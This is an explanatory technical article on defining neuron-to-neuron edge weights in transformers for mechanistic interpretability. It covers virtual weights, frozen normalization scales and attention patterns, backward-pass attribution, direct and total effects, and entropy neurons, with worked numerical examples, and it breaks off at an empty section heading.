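# Edge weights between transformer neurons: linearizing through LayerNorm, attention and MLP nonlinearities

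## What is an edge between two neurons, and why is it not simply in the weights?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers to produce a score for every possible next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, often want to treat a transformer as a weighted graph. The nodes are neurons, and each edge has a number that measures how strongly an earlier neuron, the source, drives a later neuron, the target, on a particular input.

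In a plain feed-forward network, the direct influence of one neuron on another in the next layer is the single weight that connects them. In a transformer, no single weight gives this influence. The path from source to target passes through a normalization step, often through attention, and ends in a nonlinear activation function. An edge weight therefore has to be constructed, and there are several defensible ways to do so.

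### The parts along the route

At every token position, the model keeps a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's embedding, and each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its own output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries everything one layer passes to another.

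Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from an attention block and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP treats each position separately. In its ungated form it multiplies its input x by a matrix, applies an activation function f to every coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

h = f(W_in x), output = W_out h

The function f may be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, or a smoother relative. Most recent models, Meta's Llama 3 among them, use a gated form with three matrices:

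h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), output = W_down h

Here ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(z) is z times the logistic function σ(z), which lies between 0 and 1.

A neuron is one coordinate of h at one token position, before the final matrix (the down-projection) mixes the coordinates. The same coordinate at the next token counts as a different node. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention, and its experiments on Llama 3.1 8B supply much of the direct evidence on neuron-to-neuron edges. Every neuron has an output vector, its column of the down-projection, which the model scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. It also has an input vector, its row of W_in. A gated neuron has two input vectors, one for the gate and one for the up-projection.

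Before either block uses the stream, a normalization step rescales it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the version in Llama, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, √(ε + mean of x²), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which can be folded into the next weight matrix. The divisor, called the normalization scale, can't be folded in because it depends on everything in the stream at that position. Elhage and colleagues therefore merged layer normalization into the neighbouring weights only "up to a variable scaling".

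Attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head takes dot products between the query vector there and the key vectors at that position and the earlier ones. A softmax turns these into non-negative weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. Separately, in the value path, the head multiplies the normalized stream at each position by a value matrix, averages the results using the attention pattern, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. With the pattern held fixed, the value path is linear, so doubling its input doubles its output.

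A derivative is the change in one quantity per unit of a very small change in another. A Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives between the inputs and outputs of a function. The Jacobian of a linear function is its matrix and describes the function at every input, but for other functions it describes the behaviour only near the input where it is computed.

### The virtual weight

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so one can multiply a layer's output weights by the input weights of any later layer. Elhage and colleagues called the products virtual weights. For a pair of neurons, the virtual weight is the dot product V = u · o, where o is the source's output vector and u is the target's input vector. It measures how far the source writes in the direction the target responds to. A gated target has two input vectors, and so two virtual weights from each source.

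The virtual weight is exact, takes little compute, and needs no data, but it is a poor measure of one neuron's influence on another. In a toy example, the stream has two dimensions, the source has o = (2, 1), and the target is an ungated ReLU neuron with u = (1, 3) and a bias of −3. The virtual weight is 2 + 3 = 5. The rest of the stream is perpendicular to u, so only the source and the bias affect the target.

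If the source's activation is 0, it contributes nothing, whatever the virtual weight. If its activation is 2, it contributes 10 before normalization. Dividing by a normalization scale of 10 reduces this to 1, and adding the bias of −3 gives −2, so the target stays off. With a scale of 2.5, the contribution is 4 and the total is 1, so the target fires. The source's activation and all the weights are the same in both cases, but the scale changes because the rest of the residual stream is different.

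If the target is at a later token, the source can reach it only through attention. Suppose one head gives the source's position an attention weight of 0.4, and its value and output matrices together map a vector (a, b) to (b, −a). The source's output vector becomes (1, −2), whose dot product with u is −5. Multiplying by the attention weight gives −2 per unit of source activation, before any division by normalization scales. The connection is now inhibitory, even though the pair's virtual weight is +5.

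### Interference

Many large virtual weights also have no role in the model's behaviour on real text, because neurons far outnumber the dimensions of the stream they share. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway up a 50-layer model the neurons below outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one. Their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another or to the input vectors above, and even random directions would produce some strong links. Dot products between random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so among some 400,000 source neurons, about 25 would by chance have a dot product with a given target neuron's input vector that is more than four standard deviations from zero.

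*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for learned features instead of neurons. The features are the units of a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLPs with only a few units active at a time. Among the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many were connections to features with no clear relation to games. Two features that never fire together can still have a large virtual weight between them, but that connection never affects the network. Multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features fire together made the list much more sensible. The correction is crude, however. Some tiny virtual weights rose to the top, which suggests that the ranking depended heavily on the co-activation statistics, and the method handles inhibition badly because a source that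 reliably silences its target will rarely fire alongside it.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later experiment that tied interference directly to a model's errors, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer without normalization and expanded it into virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output favours "utions" as the next token, a sequence that never occurs in the training data, so whenever this weight has an effect it makes the prediction worse. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights were among the useful ones. The model had helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude, so a weight's size alone does not show which kind it is. Turner and colleagues then estimated how much each weight changes the output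 distribution and removed the 70 per cent with the least effect. This raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, in a model whose training loss had ended near 3.33. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal and heavily hedged note, found the same overlap in magnitude in a toy network that squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions.

None of these measurements uses MLP neurons as nodes, but the crowding argument also applies to neurons. Olah and colleagues add that they drew graphs one input at a time mainly to avoid interference. On a single input, an inactive source contributes nothing, so its spurious connections drop out. Interference between two active neurons stays in the graph, as it should, because it changes the target.

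### Why the nodes are activations

The nodes in an MLP could be the coordinates of its activations h or those of the output it adds to the residual stream. The activation function acts on each coordinate of h separately, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Interpretability researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour or any of its virtual weights (apart from complications with normalization). Each coordinate of the MLP output is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the block, along an axis that the architecture does not single out.

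Arora and colleagues measured how this affects circuit size on a subject-verb agreement task, in which the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They ranked units by estimated importance, kept the top ones, fixed all others at their average values, and checked how much of the model's tendency to choose the correct verb remained. For comparable results, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and the ratio was similar in Google's Gemma-2 2B. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. Trained models also depart somewhat from the theory. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, a report from Anthropic, found that individual stream coordinates have special significance in practice, and provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer used in training.

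Researchers disagree about whether neurons are good nodes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer learned features, and in their tests transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison included only neurons above an activation threshold. They tested neurons on subject-verb agreement, a standard benchmark from earlier work on learned features, and found that neurons matched learned features for sparsity when they used a better method of scoring importance. Neurons are also part of the original model, so a graph of them has no reconstruction error.

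### Models with few connections

One way around the difficulty is to train a model in which most connections do not exist. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) zeroed all but the largest entries of every weight matrix after each training step, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. An edge in their graphs is a nonzero weight, for instance between a neuron and one coordinate of the residual stream. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits they extracted for simple Python tasks were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those from dense models. The circuit for choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

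Even in a weight-sparse model, the weights do not determine which edges matter on a given input. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found those 9 by pruning. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated their main results but also presented evidence that the pruning can produce circuits the model does not use. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, looks beyond single tasks and tests whether one can understand individual weights across the whole training distribution. The larger obstacle is that weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens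 of millions of nonzero parameters is still a challenge. The models people use are dense, so we have to find edges in dense networks.

### Three decisions

To define an edge in a dense model, a researcher has to choose what to freeze, what to measure and which routes to count. Freezing a quantity means holding it constant at its value on the current input. Researchers can freeze the normalization scale, the attention pattern or the effect of the activation function, in any combination. Each one they freeze makes the route simpler but removes a way the source could have affected the target.

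The choice of measure matters even when everything else is fixed. Return to the toy pair at the same position, with a source activation of 2 and the normalization scale frozen at 2.5, so that the target's activation is 1. The derivative of the target with respect to the source is 5/2.5 = 2. The derivative times the source's activation is 4. Setting the source to zero lowers the target from 1 to 0, a change of 1. All three are correct answers to different questions. (Some neuron graphs use correlations between activations across many inputs instead, and so bypass the wiring altogether.)

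A source neuron can affect its target directly through the residual stream, through the value paths of attention heads, or by changing other neurons that in turn change the target. Arora and colleagues define the direct effect as the influence that excludes intermediate neurons and the total effect as the influence that includes them. The total effect can be large even when the direct effect is zero, so two neurons may have a strong edge in a graph of total effects and none in a graph of direct effects.

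## How does freezing turn the routes between two neurons into one number?

The standard method freezes the normalization scales and attention patterns, and treats the outputs of all MLPs between source and target as constants. The only operations left between the two neurons are additions and multiplications by fixed matrices, so the effects of all the routes between them add up to a single number. The edge leaves out any effect the source has on the scales or the attention patterns.

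### The frozen-path formula

Consider an ungated target neuron with input vector u and bias b. Let r be the residual stream at its position just before its MLP, and let c be the normalization scale there. The target's pre-activation, the number that goes into its activation function, is

z = (u · r) / c + b

Normally c changes whenever r changes, which makes z a nonlinear function of r. With c frozen, z is linear in r apart from the bias, and we can fold the division into a scaled input vector, û = u/c. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but that step is already linear, so it doesn't need to be frozen. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the recipe to an image-generating transformer, recomputing the mean and freezing only the divisor. A gated neuron has two pre-activations, one for the gate and one for the up-projection, and the formula applies to each separately.

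Each earlier neuron at the target's position adds one term to the vector sum r. For a source neuron with activation a and output vector o, that term is a·o, which contributes a(û · o) to the target's pre-activation. This contribution is the virtual weight u · o, multiplied by a and divided by the normalization scale.

The attention blocks also add to r, and their outputs depend on neurons in lower layers. With the patterns and scales frozen, a head multiplies the stream at each position it attends to by a fixed matrix. Each of those streams is a sum of embeddings and the neuron and attention outputs from lower layers. Repeated substitution removes the attention outputs one layer at a time, leaving only embeddings, neuron outputs and constants.

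Ameisen and colleagues write the result as a sum over paths. A path crosses one layer at a time. It either follows the residual connection, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through a head, which applies the fixed multiplication just described. Multiplying the steps of a path together gives one matrix, and adding up the matrices of all paths from source to target gives a matrix P. The edge is

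E(source → target) = a · (ûᵀ P o)

The pre-activation is then the sum of all incoming edges, a similar term for each token embedding, and a constant that collects the target's bias and any other biases in the model:

z = Σ E(source → target) + Σ (embedding terms) + constant

The sum gives the target neuron's exact pre-activation, not its activation. Mazur and colleagues chose to decompose the pre-activation partly for this reason and partly because it stays informative when the target is inactive. The edges into an inactive neuron show what kept it below its threshold.

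### A worked example

The toy pair from the previous section illustrates the whole sum. The model has a two-dimensional stream, an MLP layer, an attention block with one head, and a second MLP that contains the target. The input has two tokens, with embeddings (−2, 0) and (0.75, −0.75). Neuron A, at the first token, has output vector (2, 1) and activation 2. Neuron B, at the second token, has output vector (0, 1) and activation 1.5. The target, also at the second token, has input vector (1, 3) and bias 0.2.

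Before attention, the stream is (2, 2) at the first token and (0.75, 0.75) at the second, so the root-mean-square scales are 2 and 0.75. At the second token, the head puts a weight of 0.4 on the first token and 0.6 on the second, and its matrices map (x, y) to (y, −x). Adding the head's output of (1, −1) changes the stream at the second token to (1.75, −0.25), which has a scale of 1.25. The target's pre-activation is (1.75 − 0.75)/1.25 + 0.2 = 1.

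| Contributor | Through the residual connection | Through the head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, first token | 0 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Embedding, first token | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Neuron B, second token | 3.60 | 0.96 | 4.56 |
| Embedding, second token | −1.20 | −1.92 | −3.12 |
| Target's bias | | | 0.20 |
| Sum | | | 1.00 |

Neuron A can reach the target only through the head. Its edge of −1.6 is the −2 per unit of activation from the previous section, multiplied by the activation of 2 and divided by the two scales on the route, 2 and 1.25. Neuron B has two routes, and its edge is the sum of their contributions. Additivity constrains only the total, so a single edge can be any size. B's edge is more than four times as large as the pre-activation it helps to produce, because the embedding at the same token cancels most of it.

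### One backward pass per target

In a large model, nobody could list the paths. With 32 heads in each layer and ten attention blocks between source and target, there are 33¹⁰, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, paths even among those that never leave the target's position. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a network is trained, avoids the problem. It starts from the target and works down one layer at a time, merging all the paths that meet at the same point. The algorithm is short:

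1. Run the model once on the input and store the neuron activations, normalization scales and attention patterns.
2. Choose a target and start a backward pass from its pre-activation. Put a stop-gradient (`detach` in the PyTorch library) on every normalization scale, attention pattern and MLP output, so that the pass treats them as constants.
3. At each earlier layer and position, read off the gradient g with respect to the residual stream. For every neuron that writes to the stream there, compute a(g · o). These are the target's incoming edges.
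4. At the bottom of the model, take the dot product of g with each token's embedding. Add these terms and the biases to the edges, and check the sum against the pre-activation.
5. Return to step 2 for the next target.

In the toy model, the pass starts with û = (0.8, 2.4). Below the attention block, it gives g = (−0.48, 0.16) at the first token and g = (−1.12, 3.04) at the second. The edge from neuron A is 2 × (−0.48 × 2 + 0.16 × 1) = −1.6, and the edge from neuron B is 1.5 × 3.04 = 4.56. The same two vectors give the embedding terms and would give the edge from any other neuron in the layer. In a real model, multiplying g by the down-projection matrix gives the dot products for a whole layer at once.

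Computing the edge weights takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each target. Removing sources and rerunning the model instead takes one run for each source, which measures that source's effect on every target. For a single target with hundreds of thousands of possible sources, the backward pass takes far less compute.

A complete graph still requires too much computation, so researchers compute only part of it. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 possible targets per token. On long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues work back from the output scores, computing incoming edges first for the nodes that seem to influence those scores most. Mazur and colleagues use a similar procedure and stop after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor for inputs with 1,536 positions. Arora and colleagues first score every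 neuron's contribution to the output and keep the top 1,000, which leaves up to half a million candidate edges per example. Their code runs the backward passes one after another, which they list as a limitation because it leaves much of the hardware idle.

### From attention-only models to raw neurons

Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 for transformers without MLPs. When the attention patterns are held constant, the model's output is a linear function of its input tokens. They also discussed extending the idea to MLP layers, and Ameisen and colleagues describe that extension as essentially the method they use to build their own graphs.

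MLPs are a problem when the nodes are directions in the residual stream, because a route from a feature before an MLP to one after it passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. One can still multiply the earlier feature's activation by the gradient of the later one. But the gradient through the MLP changes with every input, so a strong connection on one sentence may be weak on the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced each MLP with a transcoder to avoid this. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector that reads from the stream and a decoder vector that writes to it, much as a neuron has an input and an output vector. For two features at the same position, the edge is

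(earlier feature's activation) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The first factor depends on the input, and the second depends only on the weights. For routes through attention, Dunefsky and colleagues carry the later feature's encoder vector back through a head's value and output matrices and multiply by the attention weight. They then work backwards from a feature of interest, keep its strongest contributors, and repeat the step for each one.

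Because the second factor is fixed, they could also study a feature without running the model on any text. Multiplying its encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows how much each token would directly contribute to the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames. Ge and colleagues developed a related transcoder method in the same year.

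Ameisen and colleagues used the approach to build what they call attribution graphs. The nodes are active features, token embeddings, output scores and errors, and the edge weights follow the frozen-path formula. Their transcoders are cross-layer: a feature reads from the stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of several later ones, so the weight of each outgoing edge sums the contributions from every layer where the feature writes. An error node holds the difference between an MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation of it. Adding these differences back as constants makes the replacement model match the original exactly on the prompt. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward through the graph ends when it reaches one.

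Arora and colleagues report that they were the first to compute edges between individual MLP neurons with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies activations by gradients from a model with frozen nonlinearities. They use the original neurons, so they don't need to train a transcoder or include the error nodes that come with one.

A neuron graph has many more nodes than a transcoder graph. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have on the order of a hundred active features per token. In a gated MLP, almost every neuron is active to some degree, because SiLU outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero. The edges into a target add up to its pre-activation only if the sum includes all of these neurons, so a graph of 1,000 selected neurons leaves part of each target's pre-activation unexplained.

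The target's own nonlinearity is also harder to handle for a gated neuron than for a transcoder feature. Above its threshold, a transcoder feature's activation equals its pre-activation, so the incoming edges explain the activation directly. A gated neuron's activation depends on two pre-activations. Arora and colleagues define their edges on the activation, so they need further rules to carry the gradient back through the gate. *ADAG*, a follow-up paper (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), summarizes these rules as treating SiLU as a constant multiplier and halving the gradient wherever two signals multiply.

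The follow-up also has evidence that influence between tokens is a large part of what neurons do. The experiment took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages where each was most active, and traced its activation back to the input tokens. The preceding eight tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. The layer-0 neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position more than half of the time. These attributions include routes through other neurons, so they don't measure direct edges, but they suggest that a graph with only same-position edges would miss much of the computation.

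### Direct and total effects

The stop-gradients on the MLP outputs make frozen-path edges direct. Without them, the backward pass continues through the intermediate neurons and returns the total effect. Arora and colleagues computed both kinds of edge, and the direct ones gave more faithful circuits.

Suppose neuron A raises neuron C by 0.2 per unit of activation along direct routes. A also raises neuron B by 0.5 per unit, and B raises C by 0.8 per unit. The route through B adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the total effect of A on C is 0.6. In a graph of direct edges, adding up the paths from A to C gives the correct 0.6. If the edges show total effects instead, the edge from A to C is already 0.6, and the path through B adds another 0.4. The sum is then 1.0, which counts the indirect effect twice.

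Direct edges lose nothing by comparison, because one can recover the total effects from them. Put the direct effects per unit of activation in a matrix D, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The product D² then contains the summed effects of all two-step paths, D³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total effects are

T = D + D² + D³ + … = (I − D)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so no path has more steps than the model has layers, and the series ends. For the three neurons above, the entry for A and C is 0.2 in D and 0.4 in D², which gives 0.6.

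The series is exact for the frozen model if the graph includes every neuron. After pruning, it omits every route through a discarded neuron. Mazur and colleagues record most of the lost influence in separate error nodes. When they run out of backward passes, they merge the edges from unexplored sources into these nodes, which nearly preserves the attribution sum.

The entries of D have to be effects per unit, because contributions include the source's activation and so do not multiply correctly along a path. Suppose A's activation is 2, B's is 4, and the effects per unit are 0.5 from A to B and 0.8 from B to C. A contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to B, and B contributes 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to C. The product of these contributions is 3.2, but A contributes only 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 to C along this route. Dividing by B's activation of 4 corrects the error. Dividing each contribution by the target's activation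 turns it into a share, and shares can be multiplied along a path. To rank edges, Arora and colleagues multiply each source's share of a target by the target's contribution to the output. The result, which they call the attribution flow, estimates how much of the output passes along that edge.

Ameisen and colleagues apply the series to a modified matrix when they decide which nodes to prune. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each target's incoming edges to add up to 1. If all the edges are positive and there are no biases, this gives each source's true total share of the target. Otherwise, the result can differ greatly from the total effect. Suppose the direct effect of A on C is −0.4 instead of 0.2, A's activation is 1, and A is B's only input. The direct and indirect routes cancel, so the total effect of A on C is zero. In the modified matrix, half of C's input comes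 from A and half from B, and all of B's comes from A, so A gets an influence score of 1. This high score is useful for pruning, because both routes are active and a reader would want to see them, but it does not predict what happens to C when A changes.

Which routes count as direct also depends on the choice of nodes. In a neuron graph, attention heads are not nodes, so a route through a head is direct. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into subcomponents and uses those as nodes. Each subcomponent is a matrix built from two vectors, one for the direction it reads and one for the direction it writes. Training favours splits in which only a few subcomponents matter on any given input. The attribution graphs connect parts of attention matrices as well as parts of MLPs, so many routes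 that are direct in a neuron graph would be indirect in these graphs because they can pass through several subcomponents. Isolating a direct effect between two subcomponents requires blocking the gradient at all the others along the way, not only at the MLP outputs.

### An exact match on a single input

Also freezing the nonlinearities inside the MLPs can make an entire model linear on one input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and other families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The stop-gradients leave the forward pass unchanged and make the backward pass linear. The backward pass then gives what Golden calls the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the products should give the model's final output vector.

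For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum matched the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian, computed without freezing, did not reproduce the output. The journal version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. The method relies on the linear layers having no biases, as is the case in many open models. Biases would need their own terms, as in the frozen-path formula.

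A match this close shows that the frozen model accounts for the whole output on that input, and it is a good check for mistakes in the code. But the match follows from algebra and doesn't show how the model behaves on other inputs. For example, freezing one factor of x² at x = 3 gives the linear function 3x, which correctly equals 9 at x = 3. At x = 3.1, the frozen function gives 9.3, while the true value is 9.61. The ordinary derivative at 3 is 6, which predicts 9 + 0.6 = 9.6. The frozen function has the wrong slope, so it predicts even small changes less well than the derivative does. Golden notes that a language model's detached Jacobian likewise reproduces the output only at the input where it was computed, so every new sequence needs a new one. Ameisen and colleagues similarly warn that their replacement model can match every activation on a prompt without using the same mechanisms as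 the original.

An exact match also doesn't show that the model's output has been divided correctly among its causes. Suppose a neuron's gate outputs 2 and its up-projection outputs 3, so its activation is their product, 6. Golden freezes the gate's entire output in Llama's gated MLPs, which assigns all 6 units to the up-projection and none to the neurons that drive the gate. The rules that Arora and colleagues use assign 3 units to each side. Both methods reproduce the activation exactly, but they give different edge weights to the same pair of neurons.

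## What does freezing the normalization scale change?

A frozen-path edge leaves out the source's effect on the normalization scale. This effect is small for most neurons, but a few neurons in the last layer of language models affect the output mainly by changing that scale.

### The two derivatives

As in the frozen-path formula, r is the residual stream at the target's position and c is its scale. If r has d coordinates and length |r|, the output of RMSNorm is

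n = r / c, where c = √(ε + |r|²/d)

With c frozen, the derivative of n with respect to r is the identity matrix divided by the scale:

frozen derivative = I / c

If c can change, there is a second term:

full derivative = (1/c) (I − r rᵀ / (d c²))

Because ε is tiny, d c² is almost exactly |r|². The subtracted matrix is then the projection onto the stream's direction, which keeps the part of a vector that points along r and discards the rest. LayerNorm has the same two derivatives after subtracting the mean. A learned gain changes little. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) describes the backward pass, which multiplies the incoming gradient by the gain and then subtracts the projection as before.

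Doubling the stream also doubles the normalization scale, so the normalized stream stays the same. The full derivative in the direction of r is therefore zero, apart from the effect of ε. If we split r into its sources' contributions and multiply each by the full derivative, the results must add up to zero, however active the target is.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that when gradient-times-input scores pass backward through LayerNorm, their sum is multiplied by ε/(ε + variance). With an ε of 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 12.5, less than a millionth of the total remains. Ali and colleagues called this a relevance collapse and introduced the frozen rule to restore additivity. They attributed classifier outputs to input tokens, but the algebra is the same for neurons. The rules in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) include the same frozen scale,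 and the paper found that they track interventions better than plain gradients do.

### A source that acts only through the scale

Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the sum of (3, 0) from source A and (0, 4) from source B. The target reads only the first coordinate and has no bias. The normalization scale is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.536, so the target's pre-activation is 3/3.536 = 0.849.

| Source | Frozen edge | Full-derivative edge | Removal effect |
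|---|---|---|---|
| A, writes (3, 0) | 0.849 | 0.543 | 0.849 |
| B, writes (0, 4) | 0 | −0.543 | −0.566 |
| Sum | 0.849 | 0 | 0.283 |

The removal effect is the drop in the pre-activation when we delete a source and recompute the scale. Deleting A makes the first coordinate zero, so the pre-activation is also zero. Deleting B leaves the stream at (3, 0) and reduces the scale to 2.121, which raises the pre-activation to 1.414. B therefore lowers the pre-activation by increasing the scale, although it writes nothing in the direction the target reads. The frozen edge equals the removal effect for A, but it is zero for B because it ignores the change in scale.

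The match for A is exact only because, in this example, A supplies everything the target reads, so removing A leaves nothing for the new scale to divide. If the target's input vector were (1, 0.5), the frozen edge from A would still be 0.849, but removing A would lower the pre-activation by only 0.707, because B's contribution would be divided by a smaller scale and would therefore grow.

The full derivative is more accurate for small changes. Increasing A's contribution by 1 per cent raises the original target's pre-activation by 0.0054. The full derivative predicts this almost exactly, while the frozen one predicts 0.0085.

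There is a simple relation between the two kinds of edge. If a source contributes the vector s, and z₀ is the target's pre-activation without its bias, then

full-derivative edge = frozen edge − share × z₀, where share = (s · r) / |r|²

A's share is 9/25, or 0.36, and 0.849 − 0.36 × 0.849 = 0.543. B's share is 0.64, and 0 − 0.64 × 0.849 = −0.543. The share does not depend on the target, so a source with a large positive share moves every target at that position towards that target's bias. Computing these missing terms would take one extra dot product per source and no more backward passes, at least for routes that cross only the target's own normalization.

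In a real model, thousands of neurons write to the stream, and most have a tiny share of it, so leaving out the share term usually makes little difference to a single edge. But the shares of everything in the stream add up to 1, so the omitted terms add up to z₀, the whole pre-activation apart from the bias. The approximation can therefore work for removing one neuron but fail when an experiment removes thousands at once.

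### Credit when the scale compensates

Now let two sources each write (1.5, 2), so that the stream is again (3, 4). Removing either one halves both the stream and the scale, so the target's pre-activation stays at 0.849. Both removal effects are zero, and so are both full-derivative edges. The frozen edges are 0.424 each. Only the frozen edges reflect that the two sources together produce the whole pre-activation.

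Interpretability researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) credits Rushing and Nanda with showing that normalization can make up for a deleted layer by rescaling the signals that remain. Its method freezes the scale to stop this from hiding a component's contribution. The paper argues more generally that a component deserves credit if it was contributing before anyone intervened, even if the model could have managed without it. In Judea Pearl's firing squad example, which the paper uses, two soldiers fire fatal shots at once and both are responsible, although either shot alone would have killed the prisoner. The paper makes this argument about compensation inside attention, but it applies equally well to the scale.

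The argument is persuasive if an edge is meant to divide up what happened on the current input. It is not a reason to expect a frozen edge to predict the result of an intervention, and the results of freezing have been mixed. Edin and colleagues tested their changes to gradient-times-input on seven instruction-tuned models, with input tokens as the sources. Freezing the scale and dividing the gradient wherever signals multiply together made attributions substantially more faithful on average, but each change had a much weaker effect on its own.

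They also tested the combination that Ali and colleagues proposed, which freezes both the scale and the attention pattern. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the average relative fall in the output as they replace the highest-ranked tokens, so higher is better. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the combination raised comprehensiveness from 0.39 to 0.54 for Llama 3.2 1B but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B. These results show that restoring additivity does not guarantee a better ranking, but they do not separate the effect of freezing the scale from that of freezing the attention pattern.

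### Entropy neurons

Real models contain neurons much like source B. Some neurons in GPT-2's final MLP layer have very large output vectors but almost no direct effect on the score of any particular token. Training penalizes large weights, so these vectors would probably be smaller if the neurons did nothing. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what they do.

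The last matrix in a language model, the unembedding, turns the normalized stream into a score for each token. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions have almost no direct effect on these scores, and the neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. They make the stream longer without favouring any token. This raises the final normalization scale, which shrinks all the scores together, so the softmax spreads the probability more evenly. The model becomes less confident but usually makes the same prediction. These neurons are called entropy neurons because entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread.

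To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the final normalization scale free to change and once with it frozen. They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons. It made a large difference for the entropy neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the total effect remained. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

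One of these neurons, number 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, appears to hedge against confident mistakes. It slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong. Its average activation changes substantially when a passage repeats, because the model can then copy the next token from the first occurrence and is usually very confident. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on sequences of 100 tokens repeated once. When they stopped the neuron from exceeding its first-half average during the second half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. A graph with frozen scales would show this neuron having almost no influence on the output.

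These results concern edges from the last layer's neurons to the output scores. Stolfo and colleagues chose that layer because only the final normalization and the unembedding follow it. An earlier neuron that lengthens the residual stream vector must also shrink the input to later blocks at its position, but how often this matters for neuron-to-neuron edges is an open question. The comparison with random neurons suggests that freezing the scale is usually harmless but occasionally hides most of a neuron's effect.

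### Models without LayerNorm

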